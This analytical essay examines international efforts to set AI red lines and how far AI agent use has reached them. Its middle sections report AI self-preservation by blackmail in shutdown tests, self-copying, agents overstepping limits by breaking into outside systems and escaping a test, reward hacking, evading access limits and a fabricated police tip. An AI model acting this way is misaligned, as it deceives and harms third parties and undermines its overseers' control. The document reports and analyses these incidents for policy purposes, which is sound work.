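Governments have found it easier to agree on limits to a use of AI that none of them is known to have adopted. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement.

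The statement required little of either country. Neither had to dismantle a system or retrain anyone, so *k* was zero, and *b* was probably below zero, since a government that let software launch its missiles would have as much to fear from an error as its enemy would. The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves both countries free to use AI in the work that leads up to that decision, such as analysing intelligence or advising commanders. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that using AI for these tasks could make a crisis between nuclear powers less stable, even if neither lets AI control the launch itself. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning produced by software would still meet the terms of the statement, because a human would be making the decision.

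The principle outlasted Biden's presidency and grew broader. In its account of Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", without limiting this to nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan points out that these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, so they are not arms control. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that rivals take to try to avoid a war neither wants.

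Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the conference in Geneva was still arguing over autonomous weapons. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This was far wider than the 2024 statement, because armies already use AI in many kinds of military decisions.

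The wider principle would also be much easier to satisfy. In Bessent's second wording, no major operation should be launched "without a human being involved". A president who orders a bombing campaign is involved in launching it, even if software then proposes 1,000 targets a day and officers approve each in seconds. A single drone attack might not count as major. As Bessent described it, the principle would not clearly require either country to stop anything it is known to be doing. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

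The meeting also did not commit either government to writing the principle into law. Trump told the same gathering that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. It repeated that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it set no date for the talks. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply.

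### The REAIM summit

Nine months earlier, the United States and China had both declined to sign a modest declaration on military AI at the third Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit, part of a series at which governments discuss voluntary principles. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed the declaration, which affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, testing and training.

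The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the second summit's document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Within three years, as armies adopted a great deal of AI, the number of leading AI powers endorsing the summit documents fell from two to zero. This is what one would expect if adoption made governments less willing to accept limits.

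But the texts also changed, and some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitate. The summit took place less than four weeks after Hegseth's memo, and the US administration disliked international AI rules of any kind. If reliance on AI had made Washington and Beijing unwilling to affirm human responsibility in February, it is hard to see why they would affirm human involvement in November. They may have objected less to the principle than to being held to a text that other countries had helped to write.

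The cases fit a pattern in which great powers readily renounce what they do not use and accept only loose wording about what they do use. But the nuclear limit differs from Anthropic's in far more than timing. Two rivals promised each other the nuclear limit, while Anthropic tried to impose its own on a customer. An accidental nuclear war would also be worse than almost anything Claude could do in an office or an operations room. Governments might well renounce AI control of nuclear launch even after years of using it, for the same reasons that make them unwilling to try it.

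Anthropic's limits became known because the company and the department disputed them. A limit that another supplier's military customer quietly respects produces no lawsuit or newspaper report. A fairer test would follow one rule as the military's reliance on AI grows. Directive 3000.09 could provide such a test if the department publishes any changes or waivers as it carries out the January memo.

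## How far firms' use of AI agents has reached the proposed red lines

Companies can give AI agents a lot of work without doing anything close to what the proposed red lines would forbid. Adoption could still make red lines harder to agree on, either because firms already do what a red line would forbid or because they rely on agents so heavily that they oppose any rule that might slow them down. A red line would apply to every supplier, so a customer couldn't avoid it by switching suppliers, as the Pentagon could with Anthropic's limits.

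### What firms let agents do

There are few reliable figures for the share of firms that use agents. Surveys of whether firms use AI count a chatbot that drafts letters the same as an agent that can change the firm's software. More detailed studies cover one company's existing customers, so they can show how those customers use AI but not how common agents are among firms.

One of these studies examined about 250,000 conversations with Claude, some in the chat service and some in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of these conversations. Three independent groups, including teams at Stanford and Oxford, did the research. Counting conversations gives more weight to heavy users, because a programmer who delegates twenty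 tasks a day can appear far more often than a manager who delegates one. A delegated task is also not necessarily unattended, since a person may watch every step.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long various tasks would take a person and finds the longest ones that AI can reliably complete alone. In March 2024 Anthropic's best model could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. That length has since doubled roughly every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, compared with every seven months before. This is an eightfold increase each year, up from a little over threefold. But METR is measuring what AI can do, and a firm whose agent can do a day's work alone may still check on it every hour.

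Few firms publish what their agents have permission to do, but Anthropic has revealed a little about its own. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's security team concluded in April 2026 that internal use of autonomous agents had reached "a scale that traditional access and monitoring approaches weren't built for". Anthropic then reduced how many human and automated accounts had standing access to customer data or to model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Some of those automated accounts may have belonged to ordinary software rather than agents. Still, if a company that specialises in AI safety had let its use of agents exceed what its controls could handle, firms with less expertise have probably done so too.

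### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic also publishes figures on how much of its own work Claude does. Reporting on the company's June 2026 account of AI-assisted development, The Next Web put Claude's share of its code at 80 per cent, while The Decoder put it at over 90 per cent. In a securities filing that October, the company reported that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of its code contributions in September, according to the news site Infobae.

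The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of who directs the research. An engineer can decide what a program should do, have Claude write all of it, and check the result. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a shift that matters more for a red line, from AI that collaborates with people to AI that leads by making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

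Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Models can rate far more work than people could read, but if they tend to misjudge who made a decision, they may repeat the mistake across thousands of projects. The increase from February to August is probably more reliable than the 26 per cent figure, provided the method stayed the same.

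METR investigated independently for 11 weeks between August and October, reviewing data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

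Most of that help fell short of autonomous research. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. This is consistent with the 26 per cent, because Claude could lead many small projects under supervision while people made the most important decisions. Readers have to take much of the assessment on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

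### Which red lines agents have reached

The table grades acts that the main proposed red lines would forbid, or might forbid if governments worded them broadly. "Seen in tests" covers simulations and controlled experiments. "Isolated real use" means a few documented cases that affected people or computers outside a test, whether or not anyone intended them. "Routine" means at least one leading developer does the act in its ordinary work. "Not seen" means only that there is no well-documented public case.

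| Proposed red line | Act | Grade in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Resisting shutdown or replacement | Seen in tests |
| Loss of control | Copying itself | Seen in tests |
| AI improving AI | Leading research under human supervision | Routine |
| AI improving AI | Developing a successor without human direction | Not seen |
| Offensive cyber operations | Entering outside computer systems without permission | Isolated real use |
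| Control of critical infrastructure | An AI agent running a power grid or similar system without human control | Not seen |
| Mass-casualty weapons | Giving advice on how to build one | Seen in tests |
| Mass manipulation | Shifting the beliefs of a large population | Not seen |

The best-known evidence of a model resisting replacement comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4. Researchers placed the model in a simulated company and let it read emails suggesting that it would be shut down. The Jerusalem Post reports that it resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96 per cent of the scenarios, in one case threatening to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes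 later tests in which agents altered records, hid a change to code and coached a person to act for them.

Researchers at Fudan University in China reported in December 2024 that two openly available models could create working copies of themselves when told to. The experiment did not show that a model would copy itself against its users' wishes or survive attempts to delete it.

On AI that improves AI, Anthropic's own figures support a grade of "routine" for research led by Claude under supervision. However, the company's *When AI builds itself* says of a system that can design and develop its own successor, "We are not there yet". That could change soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.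 That extrapolation is weak support for any particular date because it relies on one company's recent pace, with a margin of error that runs from barely any acceleration to nearly threefold.

Models have already broken into real computer systems during tests. In four incidents, Claude was taking part in cybersecurity exercises whose instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The outside company that built the exercises had mistakenly left the connection open, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public products. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. These cases show that agents can take unauthorised actions in the real world, but the campaign's proposed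 red line on cyberattack is narrower. It would forbid the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure.

The nearest development to AI control of critical infrastructure is a shared standard that Anthropic has been previewing for agents that operate physical devices. Its first users are scientific laboratories and advanced manufacturers, and running laboratory equipment is a long way from controlling a power grid. Grids have also relied for decades on automatic equipment that disconnects faulty lines faster than a person could react. A ban on "autonomous control" that failed to separate such equipment from AI agents would forbid something that grids need.

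The evidence on weapons comes from a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to misbehave, using 80 environments in which it could get a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In later simulations, to satisfy an automated grader, the model was willing to give advice on building biological weapons. The experiment suggests how bad training could lead a model to cross this red line. It does not show that the advice would have worked, and Anthropic did not release the model.

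Manipulation is the hardest act to judge against the red lines. A model that coaches one person in a simulation falls far short of one that changes the beliefs of millions. Participants at The Future Society's London meeting disagreed about what should count as "material" manipulation, and pointed out that its effects vary between people and often appear late. Large-scale manipulation could therefore be happening without anyone being able to prove it.

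Even a company with complete access to its own records can overlook a violation. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. The search missed the group of transcripts containing the fourth, which occurred in January 2026 and was not found until August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later, far wider search, in which a first scan picked out 9.2 million of roughly 481 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found no other case as severe. An outside inspector would rarely have such records, and "not seen" is weaker evidence that no violation occurred at companies that have not looked as hard.

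### The unintended actions of October 2026

The break-ins happened in exercises that rewarded models for finding ways into computer systems. A report that Anthropic published in October 2026 described milder behaviour in less unusual conditions, including the company's own everyday use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four kinds:

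- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool with which Claude fetched web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though it had seen nobody.

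Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins. None of the four kinds of behaviour would clearly violate the campaign's proposed red lines. A broader rule against agents that bypass access restrictions would cover several of them, but a company could then break the rule unintentionally and without knowing it. This is less likely with a ban on a weapon, because an army normally decides to fire it. Governments would have to choose between punishing every violation, which would make developers reluctant to report them, and punishing only those that a developer had not taken reasonable care to prevent.

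### Two ways to word a limit on AI research

How much a red line on AI that improves AI would restrict firms depends heavily on its wording. A rule agreed in February 2026 forbidding "AI-led AI research" would have affected less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development, by the company's estimate. By August, the practice had become common enough that the same wording would have forbidden 26 per cent.

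This is the closest parallel in AI to the claim about weapons, but dependence may not be the reason. Anthropic had managed with almost no AI-led research six months earlier and could presumably return to its previous methods, so *k*, the burden of abandoning the practice, was probably modest. The benefit it expected, *b*, had clearly risen because Claude could now lead more of the work. The expected benefit of aircraft had risen in the same way between 1899 and 1907.

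The rule "no AI research without human approval of each new model" might forbid nothing that Anthropic does today, because people would still decide whether to accept a model, however much of the research Claude had led. The rule would stop an AI system from producing a series of successors without human approval, which is close to what most people who worry about self-improvement want to prevent.

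However, the approval could become a formality. An officer can approve a target in 20 seconds, and an executive could approve a new model in an afternoon without understanding how it works. If AI systems had also written the safety report, the executive would have little independent basis for refusing. Negotiators could ask for more, such as a minimum period for human review or tests by outside evaluators, but each would slow development and give companies a reason to object.

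They would also need to define what counts as a new model. A system that continuously updated its own weights might never produce a finished version for anyone to approve. Participants at The Future Society's meeting discussed banning such updates. That ban would be clearer than a rule about who leads research, because an inspector could in principle check whether a system's weights change while it is in use.

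Developers have begun to suggest their own wording. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan, 2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing their own successors. Kaplan's wording would permit a great deal of AI-led research if people oversaw it, so its effect would depend almost entirely on what counts as oversight.

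Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that each company adopt limits that are easier to measure, based partly on pretraining loss. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting text after its initial training, so it falls as models improve. Kaplan welcomes the idea but cautions that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks well. A company could comply with the limit and still make its agents much more capable.

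### Signs of lock-in

The clearest evidence that firms are coming to depend on AI comes from how they organise work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and the most valuable uses often meant reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Both changes would raise *k*. A company that stops training junior staff may, a few years later, have too few people who can do the work without AI.

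The sample cannot show how widespread this dependence is. All the companies were customers of the firm that ran the study, and those that tried Claude and gave it up would be less likely to take part. The interviews were also about AI in general. A bank that has rebuilt its customer service around Claude could accept a ban on self-copying agents without losing anything, so its dependence matters only if a red line would also affect the ordinary product.

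Firms that use AI agents could oppose a ban if it covered an ability that also has lawful uses. An agent that finds flaws in its owner's software can also find them in somebody else's. If a ban on offensive cyber operations required developers to remove that ability, companies that use agents for defence would lose it too. They would have much less reason to oppose a rule that governed only permission to attack.

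AI developers have more to lose than most of their customers. If, on METR's central estimates, Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI the pace would fall from 2 to about 1.2 times its earlier level, a loss of roughly 40 per cent. Across METR's range, the loss would be between about 7 and 52 per cent. These figures assume that the causes add up and that AI's share stays at 80 per cent throughout.

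Researchers disagree about how much gains in employees' productivity speed up overall progress. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require gains about ten times larger than those it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers this far too high, and guesses that progress would double if AI made employees about five times faster, rather than about 40 times. A few months later, METR found that the pace had doubled, which fits the lower guess better, though its measure covers only well-defined tasks.

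Anthropic's response to its own security problem is another sign of reliance on agents. When its controls were no longer adequate for its agents, the company restricted what they could reach, isolated the most autonomous ones and expanded its monitoring. The measures it lists made agents safer to use but did not include using fewer of them. A company that could easily do without agents might have used fewer until the new controls were ready.

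An AI use can become widespread without creating a dependence that anyone will defend. The Future Society notes that reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material "exploded in 2025". Participants at its London meeting discussed banning publicly deployed systems that can generate such material, and of the acts they discussed, this one has perhaps the clearest record of growing real-world use. Ofcom, the British regulator, and the European Commission responded by opening investigations into major AI companies over sexualised deepfakes of children, rather than treating the practice as too established to forbid. No legitimate business needs to produce such images, so the practice created more victims as it spread but no respectable opposition to a ban.

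### Cases of withdrawal

AI companies have also stopped or delayed work they wanted to do. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had begun finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April the company stopped all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month. Staff flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and reinstated those only after repairs. That spring the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features.

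The break-ins led to further pauses. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing or pausing some work but that neither was stopping.

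*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations when it published the report on unintended actions in October. Although the decision made some tests less realistic, since an agent may behave differently on stored or simulated pages than on the live web, it did not take anything away from customers.

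OpenAI gave up more when it shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had dropped the planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The newspaper reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI lost at least part of its investment in the model and several weeks in a competitive market. In November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

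| Withdrawal in 2026 | What the company gave up | Did customers already rely on it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to training environments, April | About a month of changes | No | Resumed after repairs |
| Anthropic suspends riskier training, summer | Several weeks of some training | No | Mostly resumed by the end of August |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A planned product | No | A later model released in November |
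| Anthropic cuts live internet access in evaluations, October | Realism in some tests | No | No resumption reported |

These decisions show that firms can still exercise restraint under commercial pressure. They are much weaker evidence that firms could give up something they depend on, because customers were not relying on anything that was withdrawn. Shelving an unreleased model is closer to a pre-emptive ban than to abandoning a weapon in service. A much better test would be a company switching off the agents that write most of its code, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has done.

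The companies also kept the power to reverse each decision. Anthropic could end a pause once satisfied with its repairs, whereas under a red line it would need governments to agree, perhaps including those of its competitors. But a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, and a shared rule would remove much of that disadvantage. Anthropic itself distinguishes decisions to slow down within one company from coordination across the industry. It says the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible.

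Anthropic supports a shared limit although it relies heavily on AI in its research, and it expects its figures on AI-led work to change if developers coordinate. Like Ukraine's reported openness to a protocol on autonomous weapons, this position requires little sacrifice while nobody can enforce a limit. It would be more convincing if Anthropic named a share of AI-led research it would give up once its competitors did the same.

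## Whether the weapons record carries over to AI red lines

The statements that governments and UN officials issued in autumn 2026 about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) contain no bans.

### The statements of autumn 2026

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, came closest to asking for what the red lines campaign wants. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council that the countries hosting AI and those in its supply chains should, at a minimum, "come together around agreed red lines" (Euronews, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*, 2026). He gave two examples of AI that is "too powerful": a system that escapes its testing environment, and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). The first had happened in July, when OpenAI's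 agents broke out of a test and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran code on dozens of its servers and gained full access to one.

Türk cannot bind any government, and his office had made a similar request before. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites the office's 2021 recommendation to ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. That recommendation came the year before ChatGPT made chatbots widely used, so an early request was not enough to secure a global ban.

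On 21 September the leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They want mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Such a threshold is weaker than a red line because the states that meet may decide to do nothing. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

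President Trump told the General Assembly that same day that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) that he called safety warnings a hoax, said the United States was far ahead of China, and refused to hold back a technology that he expects to outdo the Industrial Revolution. American law enforcement, he added, would rein in the industry if necessary. These arguments concern what the United States expects to gain from AI (*b* in the payoff model). Trump did not argue that the country already relied on AI too heavily to accept limits.

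The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine national leaders and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Britain, France and Japan signed it, though they were not on the September list. Developers promised to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to build ways of shutting down models "within their control". The last promise resembles the red line against systems that people cannot shut down. But the declaration sets no penalty for breaking that promise, and the promise does not cover stolen or published copies of models, which are the hardest to shut down.

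At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight. Guterres also repeated his support for banning autonomous weapons, whereas he asked for risk management of AI in general. The summit's call to action urged more investment in AI for poorer countries, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips.

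### The end-2026 deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to have an agreement in operation, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. They will almost certainly miss that deadline. When Guterres spoke, 38 days of the year remained and no government had opened negotiations on such an agreement. His own timetable, for a less demanding goal, runs to late 2027. The campaign's smaller goal was to start the process by December. The September call comes closest to that, but it doesn't mention red lines or launch negotiations.

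Campaigners wanted governments to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes", according to their letter, quoted in The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). Missing the deadline does not show that the window has closed, because the campaign allowed only fifteen months from launch to enforcement. The landmine treaty took fourteen months just to get from Canada's invitation to signature, after years of campaigning.

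Governments were also no less willing to sign statements as AI spread. By 23 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported the Paris Call, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Some signatories are companies that depend on AI more than almost anyone else. But the growing support was for testing and reporting, and the texts moved no closer to a prohibition.

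Adoption may have influenced what governments asked for. The Paris signatories say they want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", and the September signatories want stronger oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI. Governments that want more AI are likely to prefer rules that make it safer to use. They might still accept a narrow ban, such as one on releasing models that copy themselves without permission, because it would affect almost no ordinary products.

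### Where AI differs from autonomous weapons

The weapons record is a guide to AI red lines only to the extent that the same conditions hold. The table compares six of these conditions. "Wider" means the condition makes agreement easier for AI than for autonomous weapons, and "narrower" means it makes agreement harder.

| Condition | Autonomous weapons | AI red lines | Window for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
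| Number of actors | Many armies, armed groups and small manufacturers | Few developers of frontier models, but very many users | Wider for development, narrower for use |
| Control points | Cheap parts on open sale | Advanced chips and large data centres | Wider until a developer publishes the model |
| Verification | Identical drones may run different software | Large sites are visible, but their work is not | Somewhat wider for large-scale training |
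| Value to civilians | Little from target selection itself | Very large | Narrower if a ban affects ordinary products |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the enemy and bystanders | Possibly the developer's own country | Wider for loss of control |
| Telling the act from ordinary use | Difficult | Easy for some red lines, difficult for others | Depends on the red line |

In Barbados, Guterres warned that two countries and a limited number of companies hold the capacity to weaponise AI. The next day he told the Security Council that AI-enabled military capabilities were within the reach of both states and armed groups, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These statements can both be true, because few organisations can build the most capable models but many can use them. Schwab and colleagues place most frontier development in the United States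 and China. Those two governments could therefore agree a limit covering most of it, whereas dozens of countries can make small armed drones. But either government could defeat the limit by refusing it, and Trump has refused international control.

Chips give governments a means of control over AI that they lack over drones. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, so governments could withhold chips from a developer that rejected a red line. By contrast, even students can buy the small Nvidia computer that investigators associate with the Zaporizhzhia drone. The power to withhold chips may be why Türk addressed the countries in the supply chain as well as those with AI companies. The Netherlands signed both the September call and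 the Paris Call.

This advantage shrinks after training, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. If a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. The Paris signatories acknowledge that users can strip such models of their safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique that disables a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of publishing weights. If a red line limits what a model can do, publishing the weights of a model that crosses it could end the chance to enforce a ban on that model, since nobody can recall the copies. Such moments are much harder to find in the history of weapons, where bans have often followed years of use.

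A large data centre is difficult to hide, but an outside observer cannot tell whether its chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. An inspector who looked inside might see trade secrets and private data. Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to be among the hardest technologies to verify for much the same reason. AI is easier to check than weapons in one respect, because a company can admit outside evaluators in peacetime, as Anthropic admitted METR, whereas an army at war is unlikely to show anyone its targeting code. Such access helps to check limits on training at known sites but does little to find copies of a model running elsewhere.

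The clearest disadvantage for AI red lines, compared with weapons bans, is that AI has so many civilian uses. Armies are the main customers for software that chooses whom to attack, but governments and nearly every industry want general-purpose AI. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Barbados summit that AI was in some respects outpacing safety, but he also wanted it to spread faster, especially in poorer countries. A red line that made ordinary products worse would meet opposition far beyond the companies that build them.

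Buyers in the civilian market can also put pressure on sellers in a way they can't on an army. Macron wants countries to make access to their markets conditional on accepting the Paris principles. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants the power to cut off a foreign model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale". In the payoff model, losing a market would be an extra penalty for refusing a ban. In the example, the ban lost by 8 to 9 after fielding, so the loss of a market worth more than 1 would reverse the result.

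Buyers can use this pressure only while they could manage without the product. A government whose hospitals and tax offices ran on one foreign model could hardly threaten to stop using it. Such dependence is perhaps the most plausible way that ordinary adoption, even when it crosses no red line, could make red lines harder to agree. Mottley warned that "the horse has already bolted from the stables", but added that governments willing to legislate could still rein in the concentration of power. Buyers could preserve this leverage by keeping a second supplier, as the Pentagon did before it dropped Claude.

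A state's fear of its own AI system should leave more time to agree bans, but only if the government believes the danger is real. Türk shares the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Trump thinks such warnings are a hoax. This fear is also absent for mass surveillance and manipulation, because a government that uses AI to control its citizens benefits while the citizens are harmed.

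AI red lines differ more from one another than AI does from weapons in how easily an outsider can tell a forbidden act from ordinary use. Giving software the authority to launch nuclear missiles resembles nothing that a business does. But finding a flaw in a computer system looks much the same whether the aim is to repair it or to break in, and terminal guidance poses a similar problem for a weapons ban. Negotiators who want an early success would do better to begin with acts that are easy to tell from ordinary use than with the campaign's whole list.

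These conditions depend on each other. Control over chips matters a great deal only if the governments that have it are willing to use it together, and easier verification matters little to a government that does not want the limit. A ban on developing some dangerous capability faces smaller physical obstacles than a ban on drones, but the political obstacles may be larger. For a ban on a widespread use, control over chips hardly matters, and governments would have to rely on ordinary regulation.

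### The European Union's bans on existing practices

The European Union has tried that approach. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits several AI practices, including some that companies or police forces were already using. The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, regulators have been able to fine violators up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

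| Practice | Use before the ban | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Building face databases by indiscriminate scraping | Established commercial business | No general exception |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Products on sale, with some use | Medical and safety purposes |
| Predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime | Some police experiments and use | Tools that support an assessment based on facts about a crime |
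| Live face recognition by police in public places | Mostly trials | Certain victims and missing people, imminent threats, suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Social scoring | Little sign of general schemes in Europe | Covers only unjustified or unrelated ill-treatment |
| Manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people | Hard to establish | Covers only practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |

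Scraping faces was the most firmly established of these practices. Clearview AI, an American company, had collected more than 30 billion photographs from the internet and sold police forces a service that matched a face against them. The Act prohibits building databases in this way, with no exception for the police. European companies had little invested in the business, and Clearview, the best-known supplier, had no office in the Union, so legislators could ban the practice without harming an important domestic industry.

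They were much more cautious about live face recognition. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban it in public places, but national governments insisted on exceptions for the police. Under the final text, police may use it to look for missing people and certain victims of crime, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first. In urgent cases they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. In a statement on ReliefWeb, UN human rights experts call instead for red lines on AI systems "fundamentally incompatible with human rights", including real-time facial recognition and predictive policing.

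The Act also treats searches of recorded footage differently from live recognition. Police forces in several member states already searched recordings for faces after a crime, and legislators regulated this instead of banning it. The more routine practice was treated more lightly, which is consistent with the idea that dependence makes bans harder. But searching recordings is also arguably less intrusive than scanning everyone who walks through a station. And most police forces had only trialled live recognition, so their governments were protecting a benefit they expected rather than a system they already relied on.

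The Union also had advantages that treaty negotiators lack. A qualified majority of governments can pass a law together with the Parliament, so no single country can block it, and courts can enforce it against companies and national authorities. Legislators still left out military, defence and national security uses, where the government is the main user. The Act is therefore good evidence that a political majority can ban AI practices after people have begun to use them, but weak evidence about practices on which much of the economy depends, since it prohibited none of that kind.

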